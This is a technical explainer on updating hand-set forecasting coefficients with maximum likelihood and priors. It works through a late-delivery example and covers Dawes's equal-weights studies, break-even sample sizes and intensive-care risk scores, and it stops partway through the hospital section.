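# Re-estimating a forecasting model's coefficients by maximum likelihood as outcomes come in

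## Hand-set forecasting models and how maximum likelihood re-estimates them

A forecasting model turns facts about a case into a probability that some event will happen. Its coefficients are the numbers that set how much each fact counts. Statisticians usually estimate them from past cases with known outcomes. For yes/no events, the standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. A new model often has no recorded outcomes to fit, so someone has to choose the coefficients by judgement, or borrow them from a similar situation, and use the model while the first outcomes come in.

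Those results make it possible to re-estimate the coefficients, but estimates from a handful of outcomes can forecast worse than the guesses they replace. At first it may be better to keep the guesses or move them only part of the way toward the new estimates. How far to move them depends mostly on how many outcomes have arrived and of what kind.

A *hand-set value* is a coefficient that someone chose by judgement or borrowed from similar situations, without fitting it to the model's own outcomes. A *verified outcome* is a forecast case with a recorded result, whether or not the forecast came true. An *event* is a verified outcome of the rarer kind. A model of late deliveries might have 200 verified outcomes and only 15 events.

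### Why forecasters set coefficients by hand

Often there is no data to fit a model to, as with a medicine that nobody has yet prescribed. OTexts' *Key principles*, part of an online forecasting textbook, describes a process for forecasting monthly volumes of medicines and the spending on them. The forecasters use government data where they have it, and rely on judgement for newly listed medicines and the effects of new policies.

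AI forecasters now set coefficients in the same way. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a procedure for language-model agents. The agent first computes a base probability from a quantitative model, such as a model of returns for a question about a share price. It then looks for circumstances that the base model leaves out and gives each one an odds multiplier, above 1 if the circumstance favours the event and below 1 if it counts against it. The agent multiplies the base odds by these multipliers to get the forecast. The multipliers are hand-set, since the agent chooses them afresh for every question by reasoning from the evidence it has found. With three language models on three sets of live questions, the forecasts had a better Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome) with the multipliers than without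 them.

Multiplying judgements together is correct only if the circumstances they describe are independent of one another given the outcome. Two multipliers that reflect the same underlying cause count it twice, so the agent has to merge or discard overlapping factors before it multiplies. Estimating the coefficients together from outcomes largely avoids this problem, because the estimate for each factor already allows for the others. A forecaster can therefore have good reason to re-estimate even when each hand-set value was well judged on its own.

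### The logistic model and its likelihood

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability: a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, ln(p/(1 − p)). They run from minus infinity to plus infinity, with zero at a probability of one half. A logistic model adds up its terms on this scale. With one predictor x it reads

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·x

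where a is the intercept and b the slope. Adding b to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^b, so AuditForecast's multipliers are slopes in another notation.

Suppose a firm wants to forecast whether an order will arrive late, using a single predictor x that equals 1 if the supplier has never made this kind of part before and 0 if it has. With no records, the purchasing manager sets the intercept at −2.0 and the slope at 1.0. The log-odds of lateness are then −2.0 for a familiar part, a probability of 11.9%, and −1.0 for a new part, a probability of 26.9%. By setting the slope at 1.0, the manager assumes that novelty multiplies the odds of lateness by about 2.7.

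Twenty orders later, 1 of the 12 familiar parts and 3 of the 8 new ones have come late, which gives twenty verified outcomes and four events.

The *likelihood* is the probability that the model gives to the outcomes that occurred, seen as a function of its coefficients. Each late order contributes its p and each punctual one its 1 − p. If the orders are independent the contributions multiply. At the hand-set values this gives

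0.119 × 0.881¹¹ × 0.269³ × 0.731⁵ ≈ 0.00012.

Any particular sequence of twenty results is improbable, so the absolute size of this number matters little. We look instead at how it changes as a and b change.

Products of many small numbers are hard to work with, so statisticians take logarithms. The *log loss* of a single forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under the hand-set values, the log loss for a familiar part is 2.13 if it is late and 0.13 if it is on time. For a new part, it is 1.31 if late and 0.31 if on time. The twenty log losses add up to 9.03. Maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing this sum.

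Log loss is one of several scores a forecaster could minimise. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general case. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. Minimising any strictly proper rule recovers the true coefficients, given enough data and a model of the right form. When the form is wrong, as it usually is, different rules lead to different coefficients. In the delivery example, the Brier score and the log loss lead to the same coefficients, because two coefficients can reproduce any pair of proportions and both scores are lowest at the observed ones.

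### Solving for the estimates

Write y = 1 for a late order and y = 0 for a punctual one, and let h = a + b·x be an order's log-odds. The logarithm of the likelihood is then a sum over orders of

y·h − ln(1 + e^h).

The derivative of the second term with respect to h is e^h/(1 + e^h), which is just p. An order therefore contributes y − p to the slope of the curve, and by the chain rule it contributes x·(y − p) in the direction of b. At the top of the curve both sums are zero:

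Σ (y − p) = 0 and Σ x·(y − p) = 0.

The maximum likelihood estimate solves these equations. They require the forecast probabilities to add up to the number of events, both over all cases and among the cases with x = 1. The hand-set values fail both conditions, though not by much. Their probabilities add up to 3.6 late orders when 4 were actually late, and to 2.2 among the new parts when 3 were.

With a single yes/no predictor, the equations can be solved by hand. The fitted probability in each group must equal the proportion observed there, 1/12 in the first and 3/8 in the second. The intercept is the log-odds of the first, ln(1/11) = −2.40. The slope is the log-odds of the second, ln(3/5) = −0.51, minus the intercept, or 1.89. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?*, give a formula for the slope in terms of the four counts, which here gives the same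 result, ln((11 × 3)/(1 × 5)) = ln 6.6.

When a model has several predictors, or a predictor measured on a scale, the estimate can rarely be worked out on paper, so a computer finds it by Newton's method. The computer starts from a guess at the coefficients, calculates the forecasts they imply and adds up the gaps between forecasts and outcomes. The gaps determine which way to move each coefficient, and the curvature of the log-likelihood determines how far. Where the curve bends sharply, the top is near and the step is short. The computer repeats the calculation at the new values until the steps become negligible. Starting from coefficients of −2.0 and 1.0, the method reaches −2.34 and 1.88 after one step and −2.40 and 1.89 after two.

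The starting guess does not affect the final estimates of a logistic model's coefficients, because the log-likelihood has a single peak. Fox (2006), in *Notes on Logistic Regression for R Programming*, suggests starting with every coefficient at zero. Hand-set values therefore have no effect on the estimates if a forecaster enters them only as the program's initial guess. To influence the estimates, they have to be part of the function the program maximises.

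### How much twenty outcomes can tell

The curvature that sets Newton's step length also measures how well the data pin an estimate down. A *standard error* is roughly the amount by which an estimate would vary from one sample to another of the same size. For the slope in the delivery example it has a simple form, the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts:

√(1/1 + 1/11 + 1/3 + 1/5) = 1.27.

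An approximate 95% range for the slope is therefore 1.89 ± 2.50, or −0.6 to 4.4. This range runs from novelty nearly halving the odds of lateness to multiplying them by eighty. The hand-set slope of 1.0 is well within it. The likelihood at the fitted values is only 1.34 times the likelihood at the hand-set ones, so the twenty orders give almost no reason to prefer either pair.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the single late familiar part, which contributes 1 of the 1.62 under the square root. The eleven punctual ones contribute 0.09, and another hundred like them would barely change the total. This is why the number of events limits what a forecaster can learn more than the number of cases does. With so few late parts, one more can also change the estimate a lot. If two familiar parts had been late instead of one, the slope would have been 1.10, almost exactly what the manager guessed.

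The problem would have been worse if one order had gone the other way and none of the twelve familiar parts had come late. The observed proportion would then be zero, which has no finite log-odds. Lowering the intercept always makes the twelve punctual deliveries more probable, so their total log loss keeps shrinking and never reaches a minimum. It is 1.52 at an intercept of −2, 0.58 at −3, 0.08 at −5, and almost nothing at −10. The intercept therefore goes to minus infinity, and the slope goes to plus infinity to keep the predicted late rate for new parts at the observed 3 in 8.

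This is called *separation*: some predictor, or some weighted combination of predictors, splits the cases so that one side contains only one kind of outcome. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that an estimate is infinite if and only if there is separation, and *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) builds on their result. Separation also occurs in large samples. In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2008), Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues fitted the same model of the Republican vote to survey data from each American presidential election between 1952 and 2000. In 1964 no black respondent supported Barry Goldwater, so the estimated coefficient for race that year was minus infinity.

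The software still printed a finite number, which depended only on how many steps the program took before stopping. Programs stop at different points, so their answers on the same separated data can differ considerably, as *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* points out. A forecaster who doesn't notice will give familiar parts a near-zero probability of being late, and the first late one will produce an enormous log loss.

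Even if the manager's hand-set values were exactly right, all twelve familiar parts would arrive on time in 22% of samples. Counting also the samples in which all eight new parts arrive on time, maximum likelihood would have no finite estimate after twenty orders about 28% of the time.

Šinkovec and colleagues recommend a correction developed by the statistician David Firth rather than waiting for more outcomes. In one of their examples, a survey of European birds, none of 17 seed-eating birds carried intestinal parasites, and the investigators collected more birds until 2 of 30 did. In simulations that kept adding cases until the separation went away, the average sample grew to 11.8 times its original size in the worst setting. With a single yes/no predictor, Firth's correction means adding half a case to each of the four counts. On the delivery data with 0 late out of 12, it gives an intercept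 of −3.22 and a slope of 2.77.

Those numbers are usable. But the correction pulls forecasts towards a probability of one half whatever the subject, and it does not use the manager's judgement that the slope is about 1.0.

### A prior centred on the hand-set value

A *prior* is a probability distribution for a coefficient before anyone counts the outcomes. The manager might give the slope a normal prior centred on the hand-set value of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The manager would then be about 95% confident that novelty multiplies the odds of lateness by between 1.02 and 7.2, which means being fairly sure that novelty raises the odds but unsure by how much.

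Re-estimation then maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty for leaving the centre:

ln L(a, b) − (b − 1.0)²/(2 × 0.5²).

Gelman and colleagues show that adding a prior changes the computation only slightly. At each step of the iterative fit, the program treats the prior as one extra observation for each coefficient, with the prior's centre as its value and one over the prior's variance as its weight.

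A good approximation follows that needs no computer. The result is an average of the maximum likelihood estimate and the hand-set value, each weighted by its precision, which is one over the square of its standard error or standard deviation. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) states the weighted average for linear regression, where it holds exactly. In a logistic model it holds nearly, so long as the likelihood is close to bell-shaped. For the twenty orders the prior has precision 1/0.5² = 4 and the data have 1/1.27² = 0.62, so

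slope = (4 × 1.0 + 0.62 × 1.89)/(4 + 0.62) ≈ 1.12.

The data have 13% of the weight. After 200 orders with the same proportions (10 late out of 120, and 30 out of 80), the maximum likelihood slope is still 1.89, but its standard error drops to 0.40 and its precision rises to 6.2. The weighted average moves to about 1.54. Maximising the penalised likelihood by computer, with no prior on the intercept, gives 1.13 for the smaller sample and 1.55 for the larger, so the weighted average is a close approximation here.

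The prior and the data count equally when the standard error of the data equals the standard deviation of the prior, which here happens at about 130 orders, 26 of them late. A manager who trusts the guess less than 130 actual deliveries should choose a wider prior. With a prior standard deviation of 1.0, the slope after twenty orders would be 1.34, and with 0.25 it would be 1.03.

A prior width of 0.5 is not unusual. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) uses a normal prior of that width, centred on zero, for the effect of first pick in an esports match.

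The prior also keeps the estimates finite under separation. When none of the 12 orders for familiar parts is late, the penalised fit gives an intercept of −2.37 and a slope of 1.26, so a familiar part has an 8.5% chance of being late. A prior on the slope alone is enough here because some orders for new parts were late. If no order of either kind had been late, the intercept would need a prior as well.

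Gelman and colleagues prefer a Cauchy prior to a normal one because its heavier tails allow an occasional large coefficient. They centre it on zero, as a default for people who have no specific opinion. Their small example has twenty animals, five at each of four doses of a toxin, which makes it the same size as the delivery example. Maximum likelihood gives a dose coefficient of 10.2 with a standard error of 6.4, and their prior reduces it to 5.4 with a standard error of 2.2. The lower figure is easier to believe, since a change of 5 on the log-odds scale already takes a probability from 1% to 50%. The hospital scores show how the various ways of shrinking compare on real forecasts.

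### Keep, recalibrate or refit

A forecaster with hand-set values and some verified outcomes has three options. Let h be the log-odds the hand-set model gives a case, which is the hand-set intercept plus each predictor times its hand-set coefficient.

To *keep* the model is to go on using

ln(p/(1 − p)) = h

with nothing to estimate.

To *recalibrate* is to leave the relative sizes of the coefficients alone and fit one or two numbers around them. The smaller version fits only a shift in the intercept, d:

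ln(p/(1 − p)) = d + h.

The larger one fits an intercept c and a common multiplier m:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = c + m·h.

*A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* (Martin, Mamas and colleagues, 2017) explains that a perfectly calibrated model would have fitted values of c = 0 and m = 1. A multiplier m below 1 means that the original coefficients are too large for the new cases. Recalibration can correct forecasts that are too high or too extreme, but a positive multiplier keeps the cases in the same order, so the model gets no better at telling which case is riskier.

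To *refit* is to estimate every coefficient anew:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁·x₁ + … + b_k·x_k

which takes k + 1 numbers for k predictors. A refit can be a plain maximum likelihood fit, or it can carry a prior centred on the hand-set values. The width of the prior then connects it to the first course. A standard deviation near zero reproduces the hand-set slopes, and a very large one reproduces the plain refit.

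On the twenty orders the choices come out as follows.

| Choice | Intercept | Slope | Late, familiar part | Late, new part | Total log loss on the 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | −2.00 | 1.00 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 9.03 |
| Recalibrate (intercept only) | −1.86 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 29.8% | 9.00 |
| Refit with the prior | −1.93 | 1.13 | 12.7% | 31.0% | 8.93 |
| Refit | −2.40 | 1.89 | 8.3% | 37.5% | 8.73 |

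The version of recalibration with a multiplier is omitted because, with one predictor, it is the same as a refit. Both have two free numbers, which are enough to match the two proportions. The two methods differ only when a model has several predictors.

The refit has the lowest log loss on the first twenty orders because it was chosen to minimise that loss, so this is not evidence that it will forecast the next order better. If the hand-set values are the true ones, then over the next twenty orders, with the same mix of parts, the refitted model would on average do worse than the hand-set model by 0.29, as much as it gained on the first twenty. This is *overfitting*: the model has been fitted to accidents of a small sample, which makes its forecasts of new cases worse. If the refitted values are the true ones, the manager who keeps the hand-set model loses 0.29. The refit with the prior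 would lose 0.04 in the first situation and 0.19 in the second, which is a reasonable compromise for someone who cannot tell which situation holds.

The intercept-only recalibration changes little here, since the hand-set model had the overall rate of lateness about right. Its advantage is that it estimates only one number from the four events, and the standard error of the shift is 0.57, less than half that of the refitted slope. This is the usual first step in the medical literature. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, adjusts only the intercept where the outcome may simply be more or less common than among the original patients, and adds the multiplier where the original coefficients may have been overfitted.

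Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 papers that give advice on such questions. The advice is that recalibration often suffices when the new cases differ little from the old, and that re-estimating individual coefficients suits larger differences but needs a larger sample. The comparisons of equal with fitted weights cover how large the sample should be. Bayesian updating, which includes refitting with a prior, can be used with any sample size.

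The choices differ more visibly when a model has many predictors, such as one that forecasts whether a couple will have a baby over several cycles of IVF. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* took coefficients estimated on earlier patients and updated them on new patients in each of these ways. Changing only the intercept barely moved it, from −0.995 to −0.983. Recalibration with a multiplier shrank every coefficient by about a quarter. The coefficient for ICSI (injecting a single sperm into the egg) went from 0.216 to 0.161, and the one for a second treatment cycle from −0.239 to −0.178.

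The refit changed the coefficients unevenly. The second-cycle coefficient stayed close to its old value, at −0.226, while the ICSI coefficient shrank to −0.006, effectively zero. The coefficient for male infertility changed sign, from −0.101 to 0.051. A common multiplier could not have produced this pattern, because it shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion, including those that are still accurate.

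## Equal weights against fitted weights in predicting grades and diagnoses

The purchasing manager's slope of 1.0 was a guess about how much novelty matters. In the 1970s several psychologists tested much cruder hand-set values. They decided only whether each predictor counted for or against the outcome, then gave every predictor the same weight. On some data sets these weights predicted new cases better than regression weights did.

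The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to best fit known outcomes and "improper" if they come from anywhere else, such as intuition or a random draw. To weight predictors equally, a forecaster first standardises each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts a test score of 680 and a grade average of 3.7 on the same scale. The forecaster then reverses the sign of any predictor for which a high value counts against the outcome, and adds them all up.

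### Patients and graduate students

Most of the evidence comes from a 1974 study by Dawes and Corrigan. Its largest data set covered 861 psychiatric patients who took the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores, and were later diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists tried to predict the diagnoses from the scores.

Another data set covered 90 first-year graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois, with ten variables for each, such as aptitude test scores, college grades and peer ratings. Two groups of other students, 80 at Illinois and 41 at the University of Oregon, tried to predict each student's first-year grade average.

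The third covered 111 graduate students at Oregon. The predictors were an entrance examination score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The outcome was a faculty rating two to five years after admission, and the human prediction was the admissions committee's rating.

The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The random weights have the right signs but random sizes, and their correlation is an average over 10,000 draws. The last two columns are for regression weights, tested first on cases left out of the fit and then on the cases used to fit them.

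| Outcome | Cases, predictors | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861, 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades | 90, 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 111, 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Equal weights predicted better than the average human judge in every comparison. Only 5 of the 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and none did better than the regression. Equal weights also did better than the regression's fitted weights on both sets of students, but much worse on the patients, where the regression had by far the most data.

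Some of these correlations are imprecise. The admissions committee changed its rating scale from year to year, so its 0.19 comes from only 23 students and has a standard error of about 0.2. The fitted weights for the Oregon ratings came from half the sample, about 55 students.

Surprisingly, random weights predicted about as well as models of the experts, or better. In an earlier report on the same data, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) describes asking a research assistant to try them when the assistant had nothing more useful to do. Dawes had believed that a linear model of an expert's judgements predicts better than the expert because it captures the expert's policy without the inconsistency. But the success of random weights means that the experts' sense of the variables' relative importance added little. The experts helped mainly by choosing the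 variables and saying whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

Quite different weights can still produce nearly the same predictions. Suppose X and Y are two uncorrelated standardised predictors, the best score is 2X + Y, and a forecaster swaps the weights and uses X + 2Y. The two scores still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, as test scores and grades might, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum" because accuracy hardly changes near the best weights.

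Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, estimated how much accuracy is lost by using equal weights. He assumed independent standardised predictors whose true coefficients are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced them all with 0.5. Each predictor adds a loss equal to the square of the error in its coefficient, and Wainer concluded that the average loss for k predictors is k/96 of the outcome's variance. The correct figure is k/48, because his integral leaves out the density of the uniform distribution and the mean squared error per coefficient is 0.25²/3, or 1/48.

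The assumptions are also more restrictive than Wainer suggests. With independent predictors, the squared coefficients add up to the share of variance explained, which cannot exceed 1. Coefficients in the range Wainer assumes have an average square of 0.27, so a model can typically include only three of them. Three predictors would explain about 81% of the variance, and equal weights would lose about 6 percentage points of that, which is still a modest loss.

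Equal weights lost more accuracy in the psychiatric data, where they explained 12% of the variance and fitted weights explained 21%. This is probably because the eleven personality scales differ greatly in how relevant they are to a single diagnosis.

### How many cases fitted weights need

Dawes says that fitted weights predict new cases worse than equal weights when there are fewer than 15 or 20 cases per predictor. He cites computer simulations by several researchers and a mathematical analysis by Einhorn and Hogarth (1975), and notes that the exact threshold depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors correlate. Wainer reports that Einhorn and Hogarth supported equal weights only until a sample was large enough to reject the hypothesis of equal weights statistically. Wainer disagreed, arguing that even perfectly known weights would improve predictions little.

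Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), in *Comparing the Predictive Powers of Alternative Multiple Regression Models*, give a formula for the threshold. Let the full regression have t fitted numbers and explain a share P_t² of the variance in the whole population, and let the simpler model have m fitted numbers and explain P_m². The full regression predicts better if

P_t² − P_m² > (1 − P_t²)(t − m)/n.

The left side is the simpler model's loss from having the wrong weights, and the right side is the full regression's loss from estimating more coefficients from n noisy cases. Hagerty and Srinivasan suggest estimating each share with adjusted R², which corrects for the number of fitted coefficients.

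We can apply this to Dawes's table. For the Illinois grades, the adjusted shares are 0.410 for the regression and 0.353 for equal weights, and the regression has nine more fitted numbers. The left side is 0.057 and the right side is 0.059, so equal weights should predict slightly better, as they did. The break-even is about 93 students, and there were 90. For the psychiatric patients, the break-even is 92 cases and there were 861, so the regression should predict better.

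For the Oregon ratings, a regression should predict better than equal weights once it is fitted to more than about 30 students. The regression fitted to 55 students did worse, with a correlation of 0.38 against 0.48 for equal weights. The most likely explanation is chance, since a correlation measured on about 55 students has a standard error of about 0.12. The Illinois grades are therefore better evidence for equal weights, though the margin there was small.

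The formula also accounts for much of the later disagreement about a threshold. Suppose a regression with perfectly known weights would explain 20% of the variance. A fitted regression then needs 16 cases per extra coefficient to match equal weights that explain 15%, which is close to Dawes's rule, and 80 to match equal weights that explain 19%.

In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) drew samples from large real and synthetic data sets, derived weights from each sample and tested them on the full set. They concluded that social scientists should not use regression weights for prediction with fewer than 100 observations per predictor, unless the error is extremely small by the standards of the field.

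The statistics blog Minimally Sufficient (2018), in *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"*, objects that the paper presents the ordinary trade-off between bias and variance as a case against regression. It also objects that the test data included the samples used for fitting. That overlap would, if anything, help the regression weights, since they were fitted to those cases.

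*Simpler Isn't Better* repeats part of Dana and Dawes's simulations with the parameters restricted to a range plausible in the social sciences, and finds that equal weights could perform quite differently from what Dana and Dawes described. It recommends keeping ordinary regression unless a researcher has strong prior knowledge of how the parameters relate. By contrast, *Simple Regression Models* (2017) reports that equal-weights regression routinely beat state-of-the-art regression models across 60 real data sets. The real data sets seem the stronger evidence because the simulations depend on which parameter values their designers consider realistic, but neither result gives a threshold for choosing between equal and fitted weights on a particular problem.

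### From a ranking to a probability

All these comparisons score the predictions by correlation, which stays the same if someone doubles every prediction or adds ten to each. Dawes defended this choice on the grounds that an admissions committee has a fixed number of places and wants the best applicants, so only the order matters. That is a good defence for admissions, but not for someone who needs to know whether a patient has a 65% or an 88% chance of psychosis.

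Let s be the sum of a case's standardised predictors. To turn it into a probability, the forecaster can recalibrate as before, with s in place of the hand-set log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = c + m·s.

With an intercept c = 0 and an equal-weight score s = 2, a multiplier m of 0.3 gives a probability of 65% and a multiplier of 1 gives 88%. Both multipliers rank the cases identically, so the correct one can't be identified from the ranking and has to come from outcomes or from another guess. Fitting c and m means estimating two numbers however many predictors there are, while a full refit with ten predictors means estimating eleven.

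### The break-even point for a logistic model

The logistic model has a similar threshold, which follows from the shape of the log loss. Suppose the model has the right form and k fitted numbers, counting the intercept. Let β be the true coefficients, b the estimates from n outcomes, and I the average curvature of the log loss per forecast, a k-by-k matrix. Close to the true values, the extra log loss that the estimates cost on a new case is approximately

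½ (b − β)ᵀ I (b − β).

In large samples the errors b − β have covariance I⁻¹/n. Where the log loss curves more steeply, an error in a coefficient raises the loss more, but the coefficient is also estimated more precisely. These effects cancel exactly, so each fitted coefficient adds 1/(2n) on average to the log loss of a new forecast, whatever the predictors are, and fitting all k adds k/(2n).

The hand-set values cost a fixed amount per forecast, D, which does not shrink as outcomes arrive. It is the average gap in log loss between the hand-set probabilities and the true ones. The refit is better when k/(2n) < D, which means

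n > k/(2D).

For the late deliveries, suppose that the proportions observed in the first twenty orders, 1 in 12 and 3 in 8, are the true probabilities. Then keeping the manager's hand-set values adds an average loss of D = 0.0147 per order. Refitting the two numbers adds the same average loss at 2/(2 × 0.0147), or about 68 orders, about 14 of them late. At twenty orders, refitting adds an average loss of 0.05 per forecast, more than three times as much as keeping the hand-set values.

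The figure of 68 orders is a lower bound for a plain maximum likelihood fit, because its derivation assumes a large sample. About 41 of the 68 orders would be for familiar parts. In 3% of samples, none of those orders would be late, and the plain fit would have no finite estimate.

D grows with the square of the error in the hand-set values. If the manager's guesses had been half as far from the truth, the break-even would be about 270 orders instead of 68. Good guesses are therefore worth keeping for many more orders than poor ones.

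The formula also applies to partial updates. Shifting only the intercept requires fitting just one number, but the manager's overall rate of lateness was nearly right, so even the best shift would reduce the error by only about 0.0015 per order. It would take some 340 orders for that shift to be worth making. The full refit becomes worthwhile sooner because most of the error is in the slope.

A forecaster doesn't know D in advance but can estimate it from the outcomes. On the cases used for fitting, the refit's total log loss is lower than the hand-set model's by an average of nD + k/2, of which k/2 is overfitting. Since the refit is worth having when nD exceeds k/2, a forecaster can adopt it when the total log loss on those cases has fallen by more than k. Akaike's information criterion, a standard measure for choosing between models, makes the same comparison. On the twenty orders the fall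 was 0.29, far short of the required 2. With 200 orders in the same proportions it would be 2.9, enough to switch.

This test can also give a false signal: if the hand-set values were exactly right, the fall would still exceed 2 in about 14% of large samples. The chance of at least one false signal is higher if a manager repeats the check after every delivery. With very few outcomes, Minimally Sufficient recommends fitting nothing and using every case to evaluate a ready-made model, which suits a manager with twenty orders.

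### Small-sample fits in simulation

A simulation can test the break-even formula at realistic sample sizes because the true coefficients are known. Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, generated outcomes from a model with one standardised predictor, an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.3. They made 100 data sets at each sample size (15, 50 and 100 outcomes). The maximum likelihood estimate of the slope averaged 0.42 at 15 outcomes, 0.32 at 50 and 0.29 at 100.

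Newman and colleagues also fitted the model with two priors centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 1,000, which is close to having no prior, and one with a standard deviation of 1.28. Averages don't show how far off a single estimate can be, so the mean squared errors of the slope are listed below.

| Outcomes | Very wide prior | Tighter prior |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.094 | 0.201 |
| 50 | 0.119 | 0.097 |
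| 100 | 0.050 | 0.046 |

Setting the slope to zero and ignoring the data would give a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. Even the tighter prior does worse than that at 15 outcomes and very slightly worse at 50, and it is clearly better only at 100. By the formula, the break-even point is about 47 outcomes, because a slope of zero adds about 0.0106 to the loss per forecast here and refitting adds one number to estimate. The formula is roughly right, but it slightly overstates how well refitting does in small samples. The intervals around the estimates are also unreliable at first. With the very wide prior and 15 outcomes, the 95% intervals for the slope contained the true value only 78% of the time.

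Events in that model are common, at nearly 40% of cases. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, simulated much rarer events and compared ordinary maximum likelihood with ridge regression. Ridge penalises the squares of the slopes, which with Chang's settings is equivalent to a normal prior on each slope with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He fitted both to 1,000 simulated samples in each setting and scored them on 5,000 new cases. He counted an ordinary fit as unstable if the sample had no events, the program failed to converge, or the coefficients or probabilities became extreme.

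The table gives some of the results as median log losses. The last column, calculated separately, is the expected log loss from predicting the average event rate for every case.

| Predictors | Event rate | Cases | Average events | Unstable ordinary fits | Ordinary | Ridge | Average rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 100 | 9.8 | 2% | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 67% | 0.076 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
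| 3 | 1% | 500 | 5.0 | 9% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 1% | 500 | 5.0 | 96% | 0.389 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 80% | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 1% | 1,000 | 10.1 | 100% | 0.557 | 0.063 | 0.056 |

With three predictors and 100 cases, ordinary maximum likelihood does well when about ten of the cases are events and badly when only one is. With ten events and fifty predictors, its forecasts are about ten times worse than giving every case a 1% probability.

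Ridge avoids these failures, but in the settings with 20 or 50 predictors it only matches the average rate. At a 1% event rate the test set contains only about 50 events, so a score could easily be off by 0.006, and the small differences between the last two columns mean little. Five of the predictors had real and fairly strong effects in those settings, but five or ten events were too few for ridge to use them. Ridge pulls the slopes towards zero, which moves the forecast towards the average rate. A prior centred on hand-set slopes with the right signs would move it towards a forecast that already uses the predictors. Chang did not test this, but Dawes's results with random weights suggest that even rough sizes would help.

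Chang repeated the exercise on real data from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, in which 302 of 20,190 observations recorded poor health. He drew random samples and fitted a nearly unpenalised model with six predictors. The fit was unstable in 77% of samples of 200 cases (about 3 events), 30% of samples of 500 (about 7 events) and 3.5% of samples of 1,000 (about 15 events). When he added the squares and products of the predictors, for 27 terms in total, almost every fit was unstable even with 15 events. These larger models had a log loss of 0.002 on the 200 cases used to fit them and 0.045 on samples of 1,000, so they appeared most accurate when their estimates were least reliable.

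## Hospital risk scores: from expert points to fitted coefficients

Intensive care has one of the longest records of replacing hand-set coefficients with fitted ones. Since the early 1980s, doctors have used *severity scores*, which give a patient points for each abnormal measurement, such as low blood pressure, and add them up. A higher total means a higher risk of dying in hospital. Panels of doctors chose the first points by judgement. Most patients leave hospital, alive or dead, within weeks, so verified outcomes accumulate quickly. Within about ten years, researchers had replaced the panels' points with coefficients estimated by logistic regression.

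### Points chosen by panels

APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) appeared in 1981 with 34 variables, and its designers had data on only 705 patients. SAPS (the Simplified Acute Physiology Score) followed in 1984 with 14 variables and 679 patients, and APACHE II in 1985 with 17 variables and 5,815 patients. Expert panels set the points in all three (Vincent and Moreno, 2010, *Clinical review*). Yeh, Pollack and colleagues (1984) chose 34 variables from seven body systems for a children's score and gave each abnormality points according to its clinical importance (*Validation of a physiologic stability index for use in critically ill infants*).

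APACHE II was already partly fitted. Its designers turned the total into a probability of death with a logistic regression:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + 0.603 (after emergency surgery) + a coefficient for the diagnosis.

Each point multiplies the odds of death by e^0.146, or 1.16, and ten points multiply them by 4.3. The panel had already set the relative weights of the abnormalities, and the regression then used patients' outcomes to estimate how much each point raised the risk. Apart from the extra terms for surgery and diagnosis, this is recalibration with an intercept and a common multiplier.

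### What refitting added

The children's index came first. In *Pediatric risk of mortality (PRISM) score*, Pollack, Ruttimann and Getson re-estimated its weights on 1,415 patients from four units, 116 of whom died. They aimed to use fewer variables and weight them objectively, and the resulting score had 14 variables divided into 23 ranges. They then tested a logistic model based on the new score, age and surgery on 1,227 patients from six units, 105 of whom died. Forecast deaths closely matched actual deaths at every level of risk.

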